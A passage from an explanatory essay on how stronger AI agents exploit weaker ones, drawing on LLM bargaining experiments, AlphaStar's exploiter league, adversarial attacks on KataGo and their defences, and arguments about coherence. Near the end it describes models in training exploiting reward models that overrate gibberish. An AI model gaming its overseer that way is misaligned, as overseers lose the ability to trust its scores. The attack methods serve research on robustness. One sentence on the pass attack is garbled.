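|---|---|---|
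| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model helped its side in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Against a GPT-5.2 opponent, upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised the seller's share by 14.4 points but the buyer's by only 2.7. Against GPT-5-mini, the same upgrade raised the buyer's share by 10.4 points and the seller's by 6.7. In Anthropic's market, a stronger model helped buyers and sellers about equally. The seller's model therefore doesn't always matter more, and the value of a better agent depends on the opposing agent and how much room there is to bargain.

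### Deals that are worse than no deal

Zhu and colleagues told their agents to refuse deals outside their limits, but some accepted them anyway. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went over its budget in 11.8 per cent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent as a seller. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.3 and 5.8 per cent. Better bargainers were usually safer, but OpenAI's o3, the strongest overall, went over budget in 2.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

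Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. Often, the seller had asked about the budget early and the buyer had revealed it, despite instructions to do so only if necessary. The seller then asked for that amount, and the buyer agreed.

Liang and Xu also told their agents to reject offers that would lose them money. Even so, the weakest model from each of three companies accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. In these negotiations each model bargained with a copy of itself, so a stronger opponent can't have caused the losses. In 79 per cent of the loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from selling the goods. Most of the loss-making contracts came from two older models that don't reason step by step before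 answering. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, made such deals in 36.2 per cent of its negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also in the weakest group but does reason, made them in 2.9 per cent.

A mistake of this kind becomes exploitable when an opponent can cause it. Liang and Xu did not pair their weakest models with stronger ones, but *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in all 25 combinations of buyer and seller. Each combination bargained over 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the products, the seller's cost exceeded the most the buyer could pay, so the only sensible outcome was no deal.

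When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold to it below cost in 11.5 per cent of these hopeless cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller never did. Bergemann and colleagues also give each seller's average rate over all five buyers, which is 2.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those averages are exactly one fifth of the rates against o3, so the other four buyers must have contributed nothing:

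| Seller | Sales below cost to o3 | Sales below cost to the four other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 of 200 | 0 of 800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 200 | 0 of 800 |

A tester who had tried GPT-4.1 only against the other four buyers, one of them a copy of itself, would have seen 800 correct refusals. GPT-4.1's clean record against those buyers and regular losses to a stronger one resemble the situation that critics of the inference from human life describe.

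General bargaining strength doesn't fully explain the sales below cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second-best bargainer of the five, won 44.9 per cent of the surplus as a buyer, nearly as much as o3's 47.2 per cent, but neither of the vulnerable sellers ever sold to it below cost. Something particular to how o3 bargains seems to have triggered the mistake, and the models' average scores were little help in predicting it.

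### What besides capability decides the price

Shah and colleagues conclude that better language models are not better negotiators. However, they tested four small OpenAI models, each of which bargained only with itself, so their experiment could not show whether a better model would beat a worse one. When bargaining over a house, human pairs typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. Two of the models, given the same limits, typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum. When the researchers gave one side better alternatives or less time pressure, the models mostly failed to take advantage of it.

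Which company made a model can affect how the surplus is divided as much as the model's general ability does. In the study by Liang and Xu, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus when OpenAI models bargained with themselves, 50 per cent with Google's models and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. When the companies' best models faced one another, Google's Gemini 3 Pro won 67 per cent as a buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27 per cent as a seller. Swapping which company's model was the seller changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points, compared with 17 points for swapping the roles of GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini.

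Liang and Xu conclude that a model's bargaining style can outweigh its capability. Each of the three top models realised at least 98 per cent of the available surplus when bargaining with itself, so Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller don't reflect a failure to understand the problem. But when they paired models from different companies, they used only each company's top model, so they did not show a weaker model beating a stronger one from another company.

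The agents' losses from delay mattered more than either factor. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose for its side with each round of delay. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67 per cent of the surplus when the seller lost much more from delay, and about 26 per cent when the buyer did. A weak agent that loses little by waiting may therefore do better than a strong one that loses a lot.

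Knowing what the other side wants should also help a bargainer. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with car sales in which the two sides had to agree on ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Both agents used the same model, but in some runs one received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each outcome from 0 (as bad as walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal deal).

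| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The seller's own fall of 0.044 could be due to chance, with 100 negotiations in each condition, but there is no sign that the information helped it. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the lists, but they tended to offer the other side what it wanted without asking for much in return. Making them name a demand in exchange for each concession did not make the deals more efficient, and informed agents more often failed to reach a deal.

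This complicates the expectation that an exploiter who predicts people better will take more from them. In the trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues, the adversary with the better model of its team did more harm, but that adversary used its predictions to plan ahead when choosing its lies. The bargaining models could describe their opponents well but did not use those descriptions to plan. A developer could probably train a model to plan this way, which would make the same ability to describe opponents more dangerous.

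In the car sales, the final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. People show the same weakness, called anchoring, and it may help explain o3's success in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, but it then lowered its price faster than they did. It took 77 per cent of the surplus on average and still closed more deals than any other seller. If anchoring is the reason, a stronger agent may need only a bold opening offer and no knowledge of the particular agent it faces.

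None of these exploiters had the kind of training that let a weak Go program beat KataGo. Bergemann and colleagues, however, trained two small Qwen models against GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent. The small models first learned to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Practice against GPT-4.1 then increased the number of deals but reversed some of the gain in their share. The researchers blame their scoring, which did not distinguish between walking away sensibly and accepting foolishly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a well-designed exploiter could take from GPT-4.1.

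### How far limits protect a weaker agent

A reservation price caps the loss on each deal, whatever the other agent's ability. If a buyer values a bicycle at $60 and her agent never pays more, even the strongest seller can only take her whole gain from the purchase, leaving her no worse off than if she hadn't bought it. But the cap protects her only when the agent obeys it. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below cost even though its instructions required it to calculate its gain before every decision. Liang and Xu therefore recommend that a separate program check the profit on each contract when the agent is a weaker model. The program just compares two numbers, so arguments made during the negotiation can't affect the check.

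A check is harder to design when the value of a deal is uncertain. In the supply-chain experiment, the seller only had to compare the payment with its costs, but the buyer had to estimate its income from uncertain demand. Most of the loss-making contracts went wrong in that estimate. Similarly, if a seller's agent persuades a used-car buyer that a $9,000 car is worth $12,000, a program that enforces a limit based on that value will approve a price of $11,500.

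Checking each trade separately also doesn't stop a money pump. The academic who paid her dean $20 for each swap of contracts preferred every new contract, even after the fee, so every trade would have passed that check. A limit on total spending would have stopped her once she reached it, so it protects an agent with inconsistent preferences in a way that a price limit on each deal can't.

In these experiments, buyers with higher budgets bargained less hard, and the gap between the best and worst average discounts was nearly 9 points. A user could avoid this by giving the agent a low target and keeping her real limit in a separate program that approves payments. This would also keep the seller's agent from learning the limit by asking.

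None of these limits helps a weaker agent get a larger share of the surplus, and Haiku's users lost money because their agents got smaller shares. Rival sellers could help, as rival deans would have helped the academic, but all of these experiments except Anthropic's market paired one buyer with one seller.

### Whether an equally strong agent restores parity

A stronger agent would help its user get a larger share of the surplus, but matching the other side's model does not guarantee an even split. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 11.6 per cent of the surplus when it bought from o3. When o3 bought from o3, the buyer got 32.3 per cent, which left the seller more than two thirds. The seller named the first price in these negotiations, and o3 seems to benefit more from that advantage than other models do. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, the buyer got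 48.5 per cent.

If both sides used identical agents, someone who bought and sold equally often would break even, because she would regain as a seller what she lost as a buyer. But most consumers only buy, and the companies they buy from can choose which agent to use and how the negotiation begins. These consumers might have a lasting disadvantage even with identical agents, although a smaller one than they would have with a weak agent.

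Agents that are at least as strong as the other party also have some protection against unacceptable deals, as suggested by the fact that o3 refused to sell to itself below cost. Similarly, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found across more than 600 pairs of language models that attacks succeeded less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

This protection depends on how the user's agent compares with the sellers' agents, so it can disappear without any change in her own. A user whose agent matched every seller's last year falls behind when the sellers upgrade, whereas her spending limit works as well as before. She may not notice, since Haiku's users rated their deals as fair as other users rated theirs. To find out, she would need to compare the prices that different agents get for the same goods, but few people see what someone else's agent would have paid.

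## Training AI systems against their exploiters

Spending limits and outside checks protect a weak agent without making it better at bargaining. Developers can also find and repair an agent's weaknesses by training it against opponents that search for them. If the repairs last, attacks by stronger adversaries could make AI systems safer. Some writers go further and argue that such adversaries push AI systems towards coherence. Researchers have measured the effects of this training most closely in the games StarCraft and Go.

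### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top level, placing it above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how they trained it.

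StarCraft strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains only against its latest self may learn a strategy, then a counter to it, then a counter to that, and forget how to beat the first one. DeepMind therefore built a league in which some agents try to beat everyone, while others, called exploiters, try only to expose their opponents' flaws. DeepMind (2019) compared exploiters to friends who help a human player practise by exposing her mistakes.

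The league worked as follows:

1. Every agent started as an imitation of human play, learned from 971,000 recorded games.
2. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, trained to beat all comers. They played 35 per cent of their games against the latest main agents and 50 per cent against saved copies of every agent in the league. The other 15 per cent were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.
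3. Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents. An exploiter that seldom won practised on earlier versions, so that it had some wins to learn from.
4. Six league exploiters trained against saved copies of the whole league, looking for strategies that none of its players could handle.
5. An exploiter's copy joined the league once it beat all its targets in more than 70 per cent of games, or after a time limit. Main exploiters then started again from the imitation of human play, and league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. Starting afresh encouraged them to find a different weakness.

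When a main agent played saved copies, it met the hardest ones most often. If it beat an opponent with probability x, its chance of meeting that opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p sets how strongly the selection favours harder opponents. If p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, they make up about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of these games, respectively. An agent that plays everyone equally often learns to reduce its average loss, A(π). With this weighting, it instead learns to reduce its worst loss, though only against opponents in the league.

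### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues retrained smaller leagues with and without exploiters, on one map and with one race. They rated the main agents against a set of test opponents. They also scored each league by pitting its best mixture of players against another league's best mixture. A league scores well on this measure if it can exploit others and is hard to exploit.

| League | Main agents' rating | Score of the whole league |
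|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

A lead of 284 rating points means winning about three games in four, by the researchers' formula. The scores in the last column rose even more, but part of that rise may come from the exploiters, because they count as members of the league.

A weakness can fail to show up in an agent's rating. Main agents that trained only against the latest versions reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of agents that also played saved copies. But their lowest win rate against their own past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the agents that also played saved copies.

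The exploiters were specialists, like the Go program's adversary. Vinyals and colleagues counted trios of players that formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found about three million cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents.

As training went on, AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse against the main agents. The main agents may have had no flaws left, or the exploiters may not have been good enough to find the rest. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* supports the second explanation. It reports that exploiters given specific goals became much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's were.

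AlphaStar's public games don't show whether people could learn to exploit it. It played them under anonymous accounts, so human opponents had little chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues say that the games do not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play.

### Three defences for Go programs

KataGo has faced that harder test, because anyone can download a copy and train against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the cyclic attack, in which a weak program captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, giving them the same access to it as the original attackers had to KataGo.

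In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. That share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more variants. According to *Early adversarial training*, the May 2023 version beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of games played without search, whereas the undefended version had lost every such game. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against the new version, the adversary won again.

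They also found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and from a newer cyclic one to KataGo's training. By May, another cyclic adversary was beating KataGo with a larger ring.

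Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from the undefended KataGo. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new defender. With 256 visits of search, the defenders learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary they had trained against. But the adversaries kept finding new versions of the ring that differed in size, location or the stones inside.

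KataGo and the other Go programs known to be vulnerable use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of the best professionals with 32,768 visits a move. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the program used 512 visits a move. A retrained adversary won most games even when the program used 65,536.

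The table shows how often each adversary won at each level of search by the defender. The last column gives the computing power used to train the adversary as a share of that used to train the defender.

| Defender | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000) | 13% |
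| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

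Tseng and colleagues estimated the training share for the original attack at 10 per cent, below Wang and colleagues' estimate of 14 per cent. The share for the vision transformer is high because that program trained for only a fortieth as long as KataGo.

The transformer's defeat suggests that convolutional networks don't cause the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play. In self-play, the opponent has the same flaw and never exploits it, so training doesn't correct it. AlphaStar's exploiters addressed this problem, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with a varied population of strategies might also protect a Go program.

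### What the defences cost the attacker

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a program's robustness by the least computing power needed to train an adversary that beats it. This measure fixes the loss and finds the smallest budget that would cause it, whereas E_B(π) fixes the exploiter's budget and measures how much it can take. Experiments can only show that a certain budget is enough, since a more efficient method might need less. This minimum also can't exceed the program's own training budget, because a copy of the program would win half the games.

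Nine rounds of defence made the system somewhat harder to exploit. The adversary that could beat the final defender at high levels of search needed 7,337 GPU-days of training in all (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day), more than three times the 2,223 needed for the original adversary. The attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits of search also fell from 97 to 59 per cent. A new adversary from outside the nine rounds learned to win at low search after about 500 GPU-days, but its win rate stalled at 4 per cent against 4,096 visits.

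Practice positions gave less protection against an attacker who already had a working attack. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version, and needed only 293 more GPU-days of training. That was about a fiftieth of the roughly 15,600 GPU-days KataGo had trained for between the two versions, although most of KataGo's training was ordinary practice.

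Defensive training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended program won 66 per cent of its games against the version that had been through nine rounds of training. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. Most of the computing power went into finding attacks to train against, with the attack rounds using 18 times as much as the defence rounds. A developer has to find many of these attacks, while an attacker needs only one that the developer missed.

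The defences seem to have made the attacks harder for people too. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur on the team, had beaten the undefended KataGo at 100,000 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, he managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version with a cyclic attack at 512 visits. He later beat it at 4,096 visits on his third try, after studying the adversary that built larger rings.

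Even so, none of the programs learned the defense that any amateur can see, which is to capture the few stones inside the ring before the adversary closes in. A person can save the ring this way almost every time. The adversaries' variations are all much the same problem to a human player.

### Do stronger adversaries push AI towards coherence?

The argument that they do begins with a link between inconsistency and loss. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) explains this link with a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he buys a $1,000,000 liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives for less money by switching. Once no such switch is possible, his choices look as if he put a single price on every life, except when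 a purchase is too large for his budget. Yudkowsky holds that many related theorems likewise show that an agent that does not defeat its own aims in some particular way must be consistent in some corresponding way.

Nobody profits from the administrator's mistake. An adversary, by contrast, goes looking for such mistakes, which suggests the following argument:

1. Each inconsistency lets anyone who can predict it profit at the agent's expense.
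2. A more capable adversary can predict more inconsistencies.
3. The resulting losses give the agent or its developers a reason to remove them. *Optimized agent appears coherent* adds that even a jumble of shifting desires may notice that it is wasting money and change itself.
4. The agent therefore becomes more coherent as its adversaries become more capable.

Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. An adversary smarter than people might notice inconsistencies that we would miss, so the pressure toward coherence could continue long after a machine looked consistent to us. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the claim in its title, but other forces can oppose this one, so the arguments don't guarantee goal-directed behavior.

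#### Avoiding money pumps without ranking everything

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that an agent can be safe from money pumps without maximising expected utility. To maximise it, an agent must either prefer one of any two options or value them exactly equally. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even after a dollar is added to the egg. If she valued the two exactly equally, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg.

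A trader might try to exploit this gap by swapping her egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, yet she ends up a dollar poorer. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, she won't accept the egg less a dollar, because she has already given up the egg. She can keep the album without acting against any preference, since she never preferred the egg less a dollar to it.

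Thornley's proof that the rule always works assumes that she knows every offer in advance, which an adversary could prevent. But she does not need to know them if she can always keep what she has, because she can refuse the last swap when it comes, however clever the trader is. The rule does require her to remember what she turned down, so a language model with no memory of earlier conversations could not follow it across conversations.

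A comment on *Why not subagents* quotes the opposing view that systems with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments that fill them. That may often happen, but the trader gives the agent no need to make such commitments. Bales goes further. In Riley Harris's summary, his paper denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of an agent that did maximise expected utility.

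#### Limiting losses from outside

An agent can also reduce its losses while remaining inconsistent. A spending limit would cap the losses of the academic with circular preferences, and tit-for-tat retaliation can deter an exploiter. A rule about passing protected KataGo from the pass attack without any change to its network.

Measures like these weaken the pressure towards coherence. Once a simple check has capped the losses, neither the agent nor its developers have much reason to fix the underlying incoherence. A stronger adversary could restore some of the pressure by finding losses that the check allows, such as many small overpayments that each fall within a price limit. The developers might then add another check.

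#### Removing losses without removing the flaw

Even when training does change the agent, it may protect the agent only against exploits it has already met. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its practice games but still lost to rings with a different shape or different stones inside. Similarly, an agent with circular preferences that lost money trading among three job contracts might learn to refuse those trades, then lose money trading among three apartments.

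The Go results leave open the possibility that repairs can generalise. The later defenders beat all the earlier adversaries, and the last defender resisted the new cyclic attack well when it searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. That would require adversaries that find many different attacks, and making adversaries more capable may not produce that variety. An adversary that wins with the first attack it finds gains nothing by finding others, which is why AlphaStar's training repeatedly restarted its exploiters.

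#### Mistakes about facts

KataGo lost because it evaluated a doomed group of stones as safe, not because its preferences were inconsistent. It was trained to win, and no one could get it to prefer a loss. The victim of an investment scam makes a similar mistake in judging a fake trading platform to be real, and perfectly consistent preferences would not have prevented either mistake.

A defender of the argument could call the misjudgement a kind of incoherence, because the rules of Go determine whether a ring can survive, and a perfect reasoner who knew the rules could not be 99 per cent confident of winning a lost game. But by that standard, an agent would have to solve Go to be coherent. The claim that adversaries push AI systems towards coherence would then mean little more than that adversaries punish mistakes. They do, but that gives us no reason to expect the system's goals to become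 more consistent.

GPT-4.1's sales below cost are closer to what the argument describes, because they were losses by the standard in its instructions. But an outside check could have prevented them too.

### If capable AI systems stay exploitable

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave and colleagues, some of whom worked on the attack on KataGo, gave a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve the problem before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that reshapes the whole economy. They gave a 45 per cent chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35 per cent chance that it would never be solved. These are personal estimates that predate most of the results on defending Go programs.

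Their standard for a solution is low, requiring only that no one can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They would allow an adversary to permanently trick a system into giving up 10 per cent more in a trade, close to what Haiku's users lost in Anthropic's market. They would even allow an adversary to divert most of a system's resources, provided that the damage was temporary and the adversary eventually ran out of tricks.

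Cryptography offers some hope that defenders will eventually win. For centuries, codebreakers defeated most ciphers. An encryption standard introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when Gleave and colleagues wrote. However, better AI helps attackers as well as defenders. Some people still lose their possessions or their lives to cults, even though humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them.

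The group worries most about AI systems that help to train or check other AI systems. A reward model, for example, learns from human ratings to score another model's answers. The model in training is rewarded whenever it finds an answer that the reward model overrates, so the process is target-specific training against the reward model. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish. Continued training can correct an overseer's errors, but only if people notice the exploit in time. Training a model to imitate human examples gives it much less incentive to fool anyone. A final check after training is also safer, unless developers adjust the model and retest it after each failure, which gives it more chances to pass when it should fail.

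If the problem is never solved, Gleave and colleagues see several possible outcomes:

- **Mutual exploitation.** AI systems go on exploiting one another. This would probably be very destructive, but it might mostly move wealth from one system's owner to another's, in which case it would do less damage than a war.
- **Deterrence.** Each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Nuclear deterrence involves a few known states, and a missile's launch site usually reveals who fired it. Far more people can launch a cyberattack, and the victim often can't tell who did.
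- **Agreement.** AI systems agree not to exploit one another, and perhaps alter themselves so that they provably can't. Checking that the others have really done so might be difficult.
- **One dominant system.** A single AI system gets far enough ahead to defend itself against all the others. Rival developers might even build it together to avoid a conflict. Gleave and colleagues compare this to the Baruch Plan, which would have given the United Nations a permanent monopoly on nuclear technology, and warn that such a concentration of power brings its own dangers.

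Deterrence and agreements both depend on victims finding out that someone has exploited them. An attack that shuts down a power grid is obvious, even if its source is unclear. But Haiku's users showed little sign of noticing their losses, and KataGo usually detected its losses too late. An adversary that took a little from each of many deals might never provoke retaliation or visibly break an agreement.
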